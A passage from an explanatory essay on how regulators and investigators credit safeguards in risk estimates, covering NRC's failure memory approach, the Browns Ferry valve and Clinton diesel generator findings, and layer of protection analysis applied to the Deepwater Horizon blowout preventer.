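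Passing a test on the same day is still evidence that the second generator was working. If the test finds 70% of faults, a pass reduces the 0.06 in the example to about 0.02. An investigator who wants to know whether that particular generator was working should use the lower figure. NRC is asking how dangerous the underlying deficiency was, and poor maintenance that happened to ruin only one generator could have ruined both. Its rule is defensible for that purpose, but it means that a plant cannot lower the risk estimate by showing that the second generator was sound.

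The NRC expects exceptions to this rule to be extremely rare. An analyst may make one if the twin components differ in the part that failed, so that they could not have shared the fault. Staggered tests and separate maintenance staff do not justify an exception, because plants have used these precautions for years and the failure data already reflect their effect.

The models also leave out some shared causes of failure. They usually group only devices that do the same job in the same system, and the NRC advises against explicitly modelling similar parts in different types of pump because there is too little data. Plants install both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps partly so that a single problem will not disable them all, but at the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed on both types.

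### Why an observed success is not treated as certain

The rule about the twin follows from NRC's "failure memory approach." Analysts model a component that failed during an event as failed. A component that worked or never had to act keeps its nominal failure probability.

For example, suppose a reactor shuts down unexpectedly and its main cooling pump fails. A backup pump, which fails in 5 of 100 demands, starts and cools the reactor. Another backup system, which fails in 1 of 10 demands, is not needed. The analyst calculates 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or a 1 in 200 chance of an accident. If the analyst instead treated the backup pump's success as certain, the calculated chance would be zero, whatever the last system's failure rate.

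The NRC applies the same reasoning to people. If an operator stops a pump before a minor oil leak can wreck it, the analyst has to include the chance that the operator would have come too late. The analyst also has to assign some probability of failure to a repair, even if staff completed it during the event.

Two NRC programmes use these methods and can give different figures for the same event. The Accident Sequence Precursor Program estimates how close events came to damaging a reactor core, and its analysts have examined more than 900 precursors dating back to 1969. The significance determination process rates the importance of a performance deficiency, a failing that the licensee could have foreseen and corrected. If one pump failed while another was out for unrelated maintenance, precursor analysts would include both, but analysts using the significance determination process would leave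 out the maintenance because the deficiency did not cause it.

The failure memory approach tends to be pessimistic because it treats observed failures as certain but observed successes as only probable. It is sound as an estimate of how often the same situation would end badly if it happened again. It does not estimate whether the backup pump worked on the day, which the investigator already knows.

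### The stuck valve at Browns Ferry

A dispute over a valve at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama involved most of these problems. On 23 October 2010, Unit 1 was shut down for refueling, and its operators were starting one of two loops that remove heat from the core. The same loops inject cooling water in an accident. The control room lights indicated that the loop's injection valve was open and its pump was running, but no water flowed. The operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds and used the other loop, according to *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012) from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs the plant.

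Workers later found that the valve's disc, which blocks the flow, had come off its stem and jammed in the closed position. The motor had been moving the stem without the disc. In most accidents the other loop would have been available, but TVA's plan for certain fires depended on the loop with the stuck valve.

TVA had tested this valve every quarter. Its staff operated the valve while watching its "open" and "shut" indicator lights, and separately checked its position at the valve itself. Both checks showed only the position of the stem, so neither could reveal whether the disc was still attached. The tests therefore had zero coverage of this fault, and no number of passes could have restored any credit. TVA had also been warned of the fault, because discs had separated from stems in other valves at the plant.

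In its letter of 9 May 2011, *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding*, the regulator NRC cited TVA for running the reactor with the loop out of order from 13 March 2009 to 23 October 2010. The licence conditions allowed seven days. NRC counted from the valve's last confirmed success, when operators used the loop for cooling and then closed the valve, so the citation covered the whole interval t, or 589 days.

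Nobody could establish when the disc had come off. TVA dated the separation to before November 2008, based on measurements of the valve's motor. NRC considered that possible but thought it could have happened at any time since TVA reassembled the valve in 2006. Under the current handbook, these disagreements would make surprisingly little difference to the exposure time:

| Starting point | Time until the discovery | Exposure time with the usual one-year limit |
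|---|---|---|
| Reassembly of the valve, June 2006 | More than 4 years | 1 year |
| TVA's estimate, before November 2008 | About 2 years or more | 1 year |
| Last confirmed success, 13 March 2009 | 589 days | 1 year |
| Halfway from the last success to the discovery | About 295 days | About 295 days |

These figures leave out repair time and shutdowns. NRC withheld its risk calculation as security-related information, so the exposure time it used is not public. That time may differ from the 589 days, which are the period of the violation.

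TVA did not contest the violation but argued that the valve would still have worked in an accident. It claimed that pressure pulses from the running pump would have shaken the disc, reduced the friction and freed it in time. It said the disc had already come off by 2008, but water still flowed through the valve in March 2009. From this it inferred that the flow must have pushed the loose disc open.

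To support this, TVA had built a model of the valve and shaken it with air hammers. NRC found many faults with the experiment. Some parts were at different scales, the hammers struck metal directly whereas the pump's pulses would travel through water, and TVA applied the model's timings to the full-sized valve without adjustment. TVA based its longest and shortest estimates of the time needed to free the disc on one test each, run under conditions quite unlike those it had calculated for the plant. NRC also pointed to two cases, in 1974 and 2010, in which a separated disc had stayed stuck while the system was running.

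NRC concluded that it could not substantiate TVA's claim, which is a weaker finding than that the disc would have stayed in place. The 110 seconds without flow in October are evidence against the claim, but they do not rule out a later release. The state of the valve afterwards is poor evidence either way. Workers needed hydraulic jacks and heat to remove the disc, but by then the motor had driven the stem at least four more times, and according to TVA the impact had lodged the disc in its seat.

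TVA and NRC both used the 2008 motor measurements in ways that are hard to reconcile. TVA relied on them to show that the disc was already loose, but maintained that it could not reasonably have found the manufacturing defect before the valve failed. In May, NRC called the measurements ambiguous because a valve with an intact disc had given similar results. In August, NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011) described them as evidence that the disc was detached and said that a fuller review would likely have exposed the fault sooner. NRC's two positions are compatible if the measurements were too weak to prove a separation but strong enough to call for a closer look, though NRC did not spell this out.

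NRC rates reactor findings from green, for minor significance, through white and yellow to red. TVA used a qualitative method to argue for green, saying that the usual calculation left out other ways to cool the core. NRC then tried giving credit for these improvised actions, although TVA had no procedures for them. This cut the estimated risk by a factor of about eight, but the lower bound still exceeded 1 in 10,000 and the finding stayed red. The estimate without that credit must therefore have been above roughly 8 in 10,000, which left a wide margin for errors in the exposure time.

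The plant had five other valves of the same type, all of which may have had the same undersized threads. TVA inspected those five and found them intact. Under the current handbook, that result would not reduce the estimated chance of a shared failure between the two valves on Unit 1.

TVA appealed in June 2011, and NRC arranged an independent review. The rating stood, but NRC changed its account of what TVA had done wrong. It had originally blamed TVA's design control and maintenance, and then, in May, TVA's failure to follow an industry testing code. By August NRC accepted that its own staff and industry experts disagreed about what the code required. It now cited TVA's wider failure to maintain programmes that ensured such valves would work, including the decision to leave this one out of a special testing programme because TVA regarded it as passive. In its revised report of February 2012,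 TVA listed the passive classification among the root causes of its failure to detect the fault.

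## Crediting a rescue that was never attempted: the Clinton reactor in 2018

NRC and Exelon, the owner of the Clinton reactor in Illinois, disagreed about what people would have done, whereas TVA and NRC disagreed about whether a stuck valve at Browns Ferry would have worked itself free. Two closed valves at Clinton had disabled an emergency diesel generator, and operators could have restored it by opening them. Analysts use the term "recovery action" for a step people take to restore or replace a failed safeguard in time. The plant never lost power from the grid, so nobody had to attempt one, but NRC still had to estimate how likely the operators would have been to succeed.

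### Two closed valves

NRC (2018) described the failure in a report to Exelon that October. Exelon had shut the reactor down for refueling on 30 April. The plant has three electrical divisions, each with its own diesel generator. Divisions 1 and 2 can each run a system that removes heat from the core, while Division 3 serves a single high-pressure pump. Compressed air starts the generators. After maintenance on Division 2, operators did not open the two valves that let air reach the generator's starting motors. At 2:30 a.m. on 11 May they declared the generator available, although no signal could have started it.

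Just after midnight on 14 May, the plant took the Division 1 generator out of service for planned maintenance, relying on Division 2. If the grid had failed in the next three and a half days, neither generator could have started. On the afternoon of 17 May, an operator on routine rounds noticed the closed valves, and 42 minutes later the plant declared the Division 2 generator available, this time correctly. It had been out of action for 6.5 days, all that time as a "protected" item, one that staff take special care not to disturb because the plant depends on it.

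NRC made a separate finding, rated green, that Exelon had failed to notice the closed valves promptly. It recorded this as a "non-cited" violation, meaning that it issued no formal citation. Exelon then added the pressure in the starting-air pipes to the readings that operators take on their rounds.

### What a White finding means

NRC colour-codes reactor findings by how much a deficiency raised the yearly frequency of core damage. Green means an increase below 1 in a million, white 1 to 10 in a million, yellow 10 to 100 in a million, and red anything higher. NRC provisionally rated the Clinton finding white, with a best estimate of 3.8 in a million. It based this estimate on the 3.5 days when both generators were unavailable, because that period accounted for most of the risk.

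The figure is small mainly because the grid was unlikely to fail in those few days. The NRC assumed 0.17 losses of grid power per year, which gives a chance of about 1 in 600 over 3.5 days. If the grid had failed, the chance of core damage would have been roughly 1 in 400 (3.8 in a million divided by 1 in 600), and it would have depended mostly on what people did after the failure.

### Four ways to restore power

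Without cooling, the water in the reactor would have begun to boil after about four hours. The core would have been uncovered after 10 to 13 hours if pressure built up, or about 24 hours if operators kept the pressure low. NRC allowed about 13 hours in the most important accident sequence and considered four ways to restore power to Division 2 in that time:

| Recovery action | Time needed | Time available | Chance that operators fail |
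|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valves and start the Division 2 generator | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 0.20 |
| Connect a FLEX generator | 3 hours | 10 to 24 hours | 0.25 |
| Connect Division 2 to the Division 3 generator | 5 to 6 hours | 10 to 24 hours | 0.27 |
| Reconnect the grid after the other attempts have failed | Not given | Not given | 0.08 |

FLEX is the US nuclear industry's name for backup equipment, much of it portable, that plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Clinton's FLEX procedure required many actions around the plant in difficult conditions, and nobody had ever made the full electrical connection. Nobody had fully demonstrated the cross-tie from Division 3 either. The last action in the table assumes that grid power has returned. By then, the failed attempts would have left the plant's wiring in an arrangement its procedures did not cover.

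The NRC also allowed for equipment failure. It used operating experience to estimate a 7.2% chance that each FLEX generator would fail to start. It had too little data to estimate how often one would stop running, so the analysts multiplied the rate for ordinary emergency generators by five, a factor they chose by judgement, and got a 15% chance. They also allowed a 5% chance that an undiscovered design or construction error would defeat a FLEX connection, and 2% for a similar error in the cross-tie. The analysts credited connections that nobody had demonstrated, but added an estimated chance that they would not work.

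A rough multiplication shows how these numbers lead to the result. If the FLEX figures for operators, equipment and design are combined, the chance of getting no power from FLEX is about 0.33. The same figure is about 0.29 for the cross-tie, leaving out faults in the Division 3 generator itself. For the grid it is about 0.13, which covers both the chance that the grid is still down after 24 hours and the chance that operators fail to reconnect it. An accident requires the grid to fail within the 3.5 days and all four recovery actions to fail:

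0.17 × (3.5/365) × 0.20 × 0.33 × 0.29 × 0.13 ≈ 4 in a million

The NRC's model has many more steps, such as keeping the pressure down and pumping water into the reactor, so the close match with 3.8 is partly luck.

The multiplication also treats each action as a fresh attempt, though the same tired crew might have to make all of them. NRC allowed for this in at least one place. It modelled two ways to keep the reactor's pressure low, one using FLEX and another using separate emergency equipment. On its own, the second had a failure probability of 0.022. For a crew that had already failed at the first, NRC used a formula for highly dependent actions:

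(1 + 0.022) / 2 = 0.51

This is the human counterpart of a common-cause failure. The values listed for FLEX power and the cross-tie include no such increase. If the same formula applied to the cross-tie after a failed FLEX attempt, its failure probability would rise from 0.27 to about 0.64. The overall estimate would then roughly double to about 8 in a million, which is still white but close to yellow.

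### How NRC estimated the operators' chances

No plant has had enough blackouts for analysts to measure how often its operators fail in one, so NRC's analysts estimated the probability with a method called SPAR-H. It starts from a standard error probability and multiplies it by factors for the circumstances. The staff emails in NRC's *Clinton Prelim White finding* (2018) include a guide to the method from Idaho National Laboratory. The guide separates diagnosis (interpreting the signs and deciding what to do) from action (carrying out the decision). It lists eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes.

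The standard error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. For the closed valves, NRC rated stress as high because the plant would be blacked out, which doubles both values. It rated experience and training for the diagnosis as low, which multiplies that part by ten:

- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2
- Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002
- Total: 0.202

Nearly all of the estimated risk of failure therefore came from the chance that the operators would not diagnose the problem in time. Once they had, opening two valves and starting the generator would have been easy.

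When three or more factors make an error more likely, simple multiplication can give a probability above 1, so SPAR-H uses a correction. If N is the standard probability and F the product of the factors, the result is

N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

For the action part of the cross-tie, NRC combined high stress (2), high complexity (5), low training (3) and poor ergonomics (10), so F is 300 and the probability of failure is 0.23. It gave the FLEX connection the same 0.23 but named only stress, complexity and training as the main factors, which alone would give 0.03. NRC presumably applied the factor for poor ergonomics there too without saying so. Without that factor, the total for connecting FLEX would have been about 0.05 instead of 0.25, but the finding would probably still have been white.

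### One assumption could change the colour

NRC recalculated the risk with different assumptions. The colours below follow from its thresholds:

| Assumption | Risk, in a million per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| NRC's best estimate | 3.8 | White |
| Operators fail to restore the Division 2 generator 88% of the time, as past data suggest | 17 | Yellow |
| They fail 0.5% of the time, as Exelon estimated | 0.1 | Green |
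| They fail to connect FLEX power 10% of the time, as Exelon estimated | 2.4 | White |
| All human errors with FLEX are ten times less likely | 0.067 | Green |
| All human errors with FLEX are about twice as likely | 29 | Yellow |
| The grid fails 0.12 times a year, as Exelon estimated | 2.8 | White |
| The high-pressure pump is available throughout | 0.62 | Green |

The 88% comes from records of failed generators in general, many of which need repairs. The NRC used a much lower figure because closed valves are easy to reopen, so it had already given the operators much more credit than the historical average.

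The estimated risk is almost proportional to the chance of failing to restore the generator, so the finding would be green if that chance were below about 5% and yellow if it were above about 53%. NRC's 20% is well inside the white range, but it came largely from one judgement about training. If the analysts had rated training as normal, the factor of ten would not have applied, the total chance of failure would have been 2.2%, and the risk would have been about 0.4 in a million, which is green.

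The NRC pointed out that Exelon's 0.5% was lower than the failure probability of a generator with nothing wrong with it, so the calculated risk came out lower than if the valves had been open all along. A sound estimate also has to include the chance that operators open the valves and the generator still fails to start, or starts and then stops running.

The high-pressure pump was down for planned maintenance, unrelated to the closed valves, during most of the 3.5 days, and operators could not have restored it in the first 49 hours. If the plant had scheduled that work for another week, the same mistake with the valves would have led to a green finding.

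### Why the credit stopped after an hour

The operators had about 13 hours to prevent core damage, but NRC allowed them only one hour to restore the Division 2 generator. It assumed that they would then declare an extended loss of power, as the plant's procedures directed if they had no prospect of restoring power soon, and turn to FLEX. They would also disconnect equipment to save the batteries, which would cut off the control power the generator needed. Connecting FLEX would also involve some of the generator's own components.

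A crew that discovered the closed valves in the third hour could have tried to reverse all this. NRC gave no credit for this possibility because no procedure covered the reversal, operators had not trained for it, and it was not simple enough to count as part of their ordinary skills. NRC said this followed its handbook's guidance on recovery.

Giving no credit makes more sense as a rule about evidence, like the rule against crediting a tank for being nearly empty, than as a prediction. As a prediction it is surely too pessimistic, because it implies that a crew with ten hours left and extra staff on site would never have got the generator going. Improvisation might well have saved the plant, but Exelon had done nothing to ensure that it would. Under the rule, the result depends heavily on when the crew is assumed to declare an extended loss of power, so Exelon challenged that assumption.

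### What Exelon's evidence could prove

Exelon argued for a green finding at a public conference with NRC on 30 November 2018, using the slides *Division 2 Diesel Generator Air Start Isolation Event* (Clinton Power Station, 2018). It sent a written reply on 14 December. The contents list in NRC's *Clinton Power Station, Unit 1* (2019) shows that the reply had 17 attachments totalling more than 2,000 pages. NRC staff called it "voluminous" and tried to pick out what was relevant. They expected to miss their deadline, partly because Exelon had asked for a later conference.

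One attachment calculated how long the plant's batteries would have lasted with the valves closed. The generator needs battery power for its controls, so a longer battery life could show that operators could still have started it hours into a blackout. The calculation depends on physical measurements, and hindsight does not distort it. But it cannot show that operators would have left the generator connected to the batteries when their procedures required them to disconnect equipment.

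Exelon also timed staff as they responded to a blackout and started the Division 2 generator, and separately timed the cross-tie. For the generator, a timed walk-through mainly tests the action, which accounted for only 0.002 of the estimated 0.202, so even proof that staff could never get it wrong would lower the estimate only to 0.2. The walk-through could help indirectly if it showed that the work took much less than the half hour NRC had assumed, because operators would then have more of the first hour to find the fault. On the day, the plant took 42 minutes from finding the valves to declaring the generator available, though nobody was dealing with an emergency.

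A timed walk-through could be more useful for the cross-tie, because NRC attributed most of the risk there to the operators' actions. In one version of the accident, operators had five hours for a job that NRC thought would take five or six, and the estimated chance of failure was 0.79. A convincing demonstration that they could do it in three hours would have undermined that estimate. But the staff could not have ruled out a design error that would stop the connection from working unless they had connected the two divisions.

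The training records may have been Exelon's best evidence, since the rating for training was enough to decide the finding's colour. NRC received material on generator malfunctions and a 2017 course on the path that air takes to start the engine. The course predated the fault, so it was not prepared for the dispute. But this training covered the equipment, while NRC's objection was about the situation. NRC accepted that staff regularly looked for faults as part of their jobs, but rated their training as low because they had never practised finding one in a "protected" generator during a blackout with the reactor shut down.

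### The operators who already knew the answer

Exelon also surveyed 28 senior reactor operators from other plants, some of them outside the company. Each form described a loss of grid power with one generator out for maintenance and the other failing to start. A worker sent to the generator then reports that both air valves are closed. The operators had to say whether they would declare an extended loss of power after an hour if the report came at 15 minutes, at 55 minutes or at four hours. NRC later obtained the completed forms.

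At the conference, Exelon said all 28 would have stayed in the ordinary procedure for a loss of grid power. That was true of the first two versions, in which the crew learns about the valves within the hour. But NRC staff considered those versions irrelevant, because a crew that finds the fault in time restores the generator and prevents the accident. In the four-hour version, at least eight of the 28 said they would declare an extended loss of power, or should already have done so. One of them thought the generator might still be the quickest way to restore power, but saw no option under Clinton's procedure except to declare an extended loss.

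The full results still gave Exelon some support, since most of the operators may have been willing to keep trying for more than an hour. Suppose every crew that stayed in the ordinary procedure eventually found the valves, and every crew that declared an extended loss of power never went back to the generator. Because 8 of the 28 were in the second group, the estimate would fall from 3.8 to about 1.1 in a million. Even on this very favourable reading, the finding would only just stay white. If none of the 28 had been in that group, it would have been clearly green.

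An NRC analyst argued that Exelon had given incomplete information to influence the decision, and asked for the matter to go to investigators. The analyst had almost asked for a blank copy of the survey instead of the completed forms, and would then not have seen the eight answers. NRC's regional lawyer advised that a violation was not clearly evident, and managers decided in February 2019 not to pursue the matter. They also noted that the information had not affected a decision, since NRC was still considering the case.

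At a meeting about the allegation that month, NRC staff said that Exelon's presentation and written reply did not seem persuasive enough to change the enforcement outcome. But the agency had not yet settled the rating. Its managers asked for more sensitivity calculations later in February, and staff were circulating drafts of the final letter in March. NRC withheld most of that discussion when it released the emails. It issued its final decision on 1 April 2019.

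Even if Exelon had reported every answer, the survey could not have shown how quickly operators would have found the fault, because they read on the form that the valves were closed and when the crew would learn of it. The dispute was about that discovery, and NRC's estimate of 0.202 was almost entirely the chance that a crew would not make it within an hour. Knowing the answer may also have made the fault seem more obvious to the operators than it was, because people who know how a problem turned out tend to overestimate how easily they would have solved it.

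The valves went unnoticed for 6.5 days, but that is poor evidence that operators would have missed them if the generator had been needed, because no alarm had given anyone a reason to look at its air supply. In a blackout, the control room would have known within seconds that the generator had failed to start and would have sent somebody to find out why.

A fairer test would put crews in a simulator without warning them about the valves and see how many found the fault within the hour. Even if 28 crews took the test and all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10% at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 55 successes without a failure to show that the rate was below the roughly 5% that separates green from white, and about 600 to support Exelon's 0.5%. NRC works with best estimates and would not demand that much confidence, so 28 successes in a blind test might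 well have persuaded it to lower its 20% estimate.

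## Protection layers in process safety and the Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

The NRC gave the operators at Clinton a 75% chance of connecting a FLEX generator, although nobody had ever made the full electrical connection. Layer of protection analysis, a method of multiplying failure probabilities that many oil and chemical companies use, is stricter. A safeguard must pass three tests before the analyst may assign it any failure probability. Safeguards that pass are called independent protection layers, but many useful safeguards do not qualify.

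The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, described the method in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), its report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The analyst compares the estimated risk with the highest risk the company will accept. If the risk is too high, the company can add a layer and the analyst repeats the calculation. New layers cost money, so a company may be tempted to count an existing safeguard as the extra layer instead.

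### Three tests for a protection layer

A protection layer must be effective, meaning it can stop the accident if it works as designed. It must be independent of whatever started the accident and of the other layers. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check that it performs as claimed.

A safeguard that helps but cannot prevent the accident fails the test of effectiveness. Sklet reports that CCPS defines a protection layer as "capable of preventing a scenario from proceeding to the undesired consequences". An international standard for offshore installations requires only that a barrier reduce the probability or consequences of an accident. Sprinklers that keep a fire small would meet the offshore standard but would not be a protection layer against the fire itself. They might still be a protection layer against the fire spreading to the next tank, if the analyst was treating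 that spread as the accident.

Suppose a sensor, a controller and a valve together keep the pressure in a vessel within limits, and this control loop fails once in ten years. If nothing else intervenes, the vessel bursts. The plant has a high-pressure alarm that uses the same sensor, a relief valve with no inspection record, and a written but never rehearsed procedure for shutting off the feed by hand.

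The alarm fails the test of independence. If the sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller lets the pressure rise and the alarm stays silent. Suppose that half of all loop failures start with the sensor, and that the alarm otherwise fails to bring a response 1 time in 10. Its real failure probability in this accident is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

An analyst who used 0.1 for the alarm's failure probability would understate the risk by a factor of more than five. Layer of protection analysis gives the alarm no credit, which slightly overstates the risk. After a near miss, an investigator can be more exact by examining the broken part. If the valve jammed while the sensor was reading correctly, the alarm was independent of that failure, and its ordinary failure probability of 0.1 applies.

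The relief valve opens by spring pressure and needs no sensor, so it is independent. If it is large enough for the full flow, it is also effective. But without inspection records, nobody can tell whether it has corroded shut, so it fails the test of auditability, even if the plant inspected it and lost the records. If an investigator removed the valve and it opened at the right pressure in a bench test, it would probably have opened on the day of the incident too. That result still would not justify the company in claiming a low failure probability for the next year.

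The undrilled procedure may fail all three tests. If the vessel bursts ten minutes after the pressure starts to rise, and operators need twelve to notice, decide and reach the valve, the procedure is useless, but the company would learn this only from a drill. An auditor can confirm that the document exists and that staff have signed it, but this is little evidence that they could carry it out. If operators rely on the faulty sensor to learn about the pressure, the procedure isn't independent either. More generally, the CSB notes that a failure of training or procedures may be what starts the accident.

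If the analyst had credited all three safeguards, with failure probabilities of 0.1 for the alarm, 0.01 for the relief valve and 0.1 for the procedure, the estimate would have been one burst vessel in 100,000 years. With none of them credited, it is one in ten years. As with the late recovery at Clinton, the stricter estimate reflects the evidence but is a poor prediction. The company can improve it cheaply by testing the relief valve.

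### Recording a safeguard that never acted

Process safety investigators often draw barriers on diagrams such as the bow-tie, which places a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the connecting lines. In the CSB's bow-tie for the Deepwater Horizon, the central event is oil and gas entering the riser, the wide pipe between the well and the rig. The barriers before it include the cement at the bottom of the well and the crew's vigilance, and those after it include the control of ignition sources. Side branches show how a barrier might decay, for example through poor maintenance. The diagram shows which barriers ought to be in place, but it has no standard mark for whether a barrier was working at a given time.

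In the basic form of Tripod Beta, an accident investigation method that grew out of research for Shell, the investigator marks each barrier as effective, failed or missing. A relief valve that never had to open fits none of these states. It was present, nobody saw it fail, and calling it effective assumes that it would have opened if needed. An investigator who uses only these states has to leave the valve off the diagram or guess.

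The US Department of Energy's category for barriers that were in place but not used comes closer to "present, effect unknown", but a valve tested last week and one untested for ten years would get the same label. European aviation instead classifies barriers by the evidence for them, as "known" or "assumed". A full record would need to include both whether the safeguard faced a demand and how good the evidence of its condition is.

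Investigators also disagree about what belongs on such a diagram. Sklet observes that one Scandinavian style of investigation seems to treat almost every organisational influence as a barrier. He would separate barriers from the factors that affect their performance. If a second worker checks a pipe joint for mistakes, the check is a barrier against leaks, and the worker's competence is an influencing factor. An investigator who lists both as barriers could count one weakness twice, or credit good training as if it could stop a leak by itself.

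The check valves at the bottom of the Macondo well, which the Deepwater Horizon was drilling, were meant to let fluid flow down through the well's steel lining but not back up. Crews install such valves propped open and must then "convert" them so that they can close. The CSB did not count them as a barrier because it considered check valves unreliable and impossible to test independently. It also reasoned that these valves had either never been converted or had failed, since its analysis indicated that the oil and gas had not come mainly through breaks in the lining.

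The first argument would exclude check valves from any well, even one where they held. The second applies only to Macondo but is much stronger, because it rests on what happened there. The agency did not need to determine whether the valves were unconverted or broken, since they gave no protection either way.

BP, which was developing the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, gave another safeguard more credit. Both required two barriers during various stages of the work and accepted an open blowout preventer as one, assuming that the crew or an automatic system would close it in time.

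### The blowout preventer and its automatic trigger

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on the wellhead, and at Macondo it stood about 5,000 feet below the sea surface. Drill pipe runs down through it. Steel-backed pipe rams and rubber rings called annular preventers close around the pipe and seal the gap. For emergencies, the blind shear ram has two blades designed to move in from opposite sides, cut the pipe and seal the hole. The casing shear ram can cut thicker steel but does not form a seal.

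Drillers need the preventer when oil or gas pushes into the well, which they call a kick. Estimates of how often they need it depend on which kicks are counted. In 2009 Transocean recorded 71 kicks, or 0.6 per rig. In six of them, or 0.05 per rig, mud and gas got past the preventer and onto the rig. The CSB points out that any kick can become a blowout. If a preventer failed in 1 of 100 demands, a company would expect one failure in 2,000 rig-years if it counted only those six kicks, and one in about 170 if it counted all 71.

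If the rig lost contact with the preventer, an automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the blind shear ram. The crew had to arm it from the rig. It would then activate if three things happened together: the preventer lost electrical power and signals from the rig, its two control pods lost contact with each other, and it lost hydraulic pressure from the rig.

The blue pod and the yellow pod did the same job. Each contained two computers, each with its own 9-volt battery. Each computer controlled one of two wire coils around a small valve, and both coils drew current from a single 27-volt battery in the pod. Current in either coil should have been enough to open the valve, which released the hydraulic fluid that drove the ram's blades. Any one of the four computers should therefore have been able to close the ram.

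Neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required anyone to test the deadman. The ram's design was also a problem, because the 6⅝-inch pipe the crew had used for all the drilling before 20 April 2010 exceeded the manufacturer's published cutting capability for this ram. On the day of the accident, narrower 5½-inch pipe happened to run through the preventer. In NRC's terms, the ram's ability to cut the pipe that evening was close to an as-found condition.

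### The night of the accident

The crew had misread pressure tests and believed that cement had sealed the bottom of the well. They began replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater, and the lighter column could no longer hold back the oil and gas. At about 9:43 p.m., with mud and gas already reaching the rig, the crew closed an annular preventer. The CSB infers that it did not seal because the pressure in the drill pipe stayed between 400 and 1,800 pounds per square inch (psi) instead of climbing above 5,000.

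At about 9:47 p.m. the pressure climbed to 5,730 psi, which indicates that one or more pipe rams had sealed the well. But the gas already above the preventer kept rising, and two minutes later the rig exploded, killing eleven people. A few minutes after the explosion, someone on the bridge pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and released the rig from the well, but neither happened. The explosion had probably cut the cables and hydraulic line, and the loss of both should have triggered the deadman.

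On the morning of 22 April, an underwater vehicle cut a plunger on the preventer to trigger the autoshear, a separate hydraulic system for closing the same ram. The well kept flowing, and the rig sank that day. Investigators in both later inquiries agreed that the ram had partly closed at some point. They had to work out whether it had done so on 20 or 22 April, and why it had not sealed the well.

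### What the first examination found

Salvage crews raised the preventer in September 2010, and the US government hired the Norwegian engineering firm Det Norske Veritas to examine it. The firm's *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011) describes how it scanned the rams with lasers and matched eight pieces of drill pipe by their cut and broken ends. The pipe was off-centre when the blades met it, so part of it lay outside the cutting surfaces. That part became trapped between the two halves of the ram and kept them from closing fully.

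The firm attributed the pipe's position to the force of the flowing well. A tool joint, the thick connection between two lengths of pipe, had risen until the closed annular preventer stopped it. Further down, the pipe rams kept the pipe from moving sideways. The flow kept pushing the pipe upwards, so the section between the preventer and the rams bowed until it touched the wall just above the blind shear ram.

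Det Norske Veritas thought that the pipe had most likely bowed as soon as the well began to flow, so the ram would have trapped it whichever system closed the blades. That timing is hard to reconcile with the firm's own explanation of the bowing, which depends on closed pipe rams, because the pressure record suggests that these did not seal until 9:47 p.m. The exact timing hardly matters for the deadman, which could not have fired before the explosion at 9:49.

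The firm concluded that the evidence pointed to the autoshear having activated the ram on 22 April, but it could not rule out the deadman on 20 April. The blue pod's 27-volt battery was too weak in tests to open the small valve that controlled the ram. The corresponding valve from the yellow pod gave inconsistent results. The firm recommended dismantling this valve and opening the pods' electronics to find out why.

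### Two faults that may have cancelled out

Five days after the firm's report, a court ordered a second round of tests. Det Norske Veritas ran them, but the order did not allow it to interpret the results. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014), written for the CSB, records that BP funded the tests and that neither the contractor nor the CSB could attend. The CSB obtained the results later.

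The second round of tests found that the yellow pod's valve was miswired. When current ran through both coils, their magnetic fields opposed each other and the valve stayed shut. The tests also revealed that, in the first examination, the test equipment's switches for powering one coil had powered both, and the setting for both had powered only one. Once the CSB corrected for this, the results made sense. The valve always opened when only one coil had power and, with one exception, stayed shut when both did.

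The deadman was designed to power both coils, so the yellow pod should have failed every time. Yet it had closed the ram in all three full tests of the first examination, though with a delay in the first test. The CSB concluded that the likely cause was one of the 9-volt batteries, which failed when tested under a realistic load in the second round. If that battery had run flat during the first full test, one coil would have lost its command, and the other could then have opened the valve. The agency deliberately miswired a valve of the same type and cut the power to one side, and the valve behaved the same way.

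The CSB then applied this explanation to the night of the accident. Batteries deliver less power in the cold, and the tests had taken place at about 21°C, while the sea floor was near 2°C. Heat from the electronics may have kept the battery at about 16°C, but the CSB calculated that even this was cold enough to make a difference. It concluded that the battery, which barely worked on land, had probably failed on the sea floor, and that the yellow pod had therefore most likely fired on 20 April.

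This would mean that the pod worked because it had two faults. If a technician had replaced the flat battery and left the wiring alone, the deadman would probably have failed. An assessor following NRC's rules could hardly credit the pod on that basis, because nobody had ensured that the battery would be flat.

The conclusion also has weak points. In the test closest in time to the accident, when salvage crews first raised the yellow pod in May 2010, its valve did not open. The agency's account fits that result only if the battery had recovered enough in the warmer air to power the opposing coil. The agency could not confirm a photograph that Transocean said showed the yellow pod's deadman armed ten days before the accident. It also could not rule out that a slight delay between the two coils had occasionally let the wrongly wired valve open, moving the blades part of the way.

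The blue pod had missing, broken and wrongly connected wires. The CSB believes that these faults made the pod behave as if it had lost contact with the rig and drain its 27-volt battery before the accident. Nobody tested when or how the faults arose. Transocean suggested that the pod had fired successfully on 20 April and used up its battery afterwards. The CSB rejected this, but the flat battery alone is consistent with both explanations, because engineers did not examine the pod at the surface until July.

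### Why the pipe was off-centre

The agency agreed with Det Norske Veritas that the pipe had been trapped but disagreed about what had bent it. Its modelling indicated that the force of the flow was too weak to bend the pipe by itself. The agency attributed most of the bending to the pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe.

No pipe is perfectly straight. On the outer side of a slight bend, the wall is a little longer than on the inner side, so the pressure inside pushes on a larger area and bends the pipe further. Engineers add this effect to any squeezing force along the pipe:

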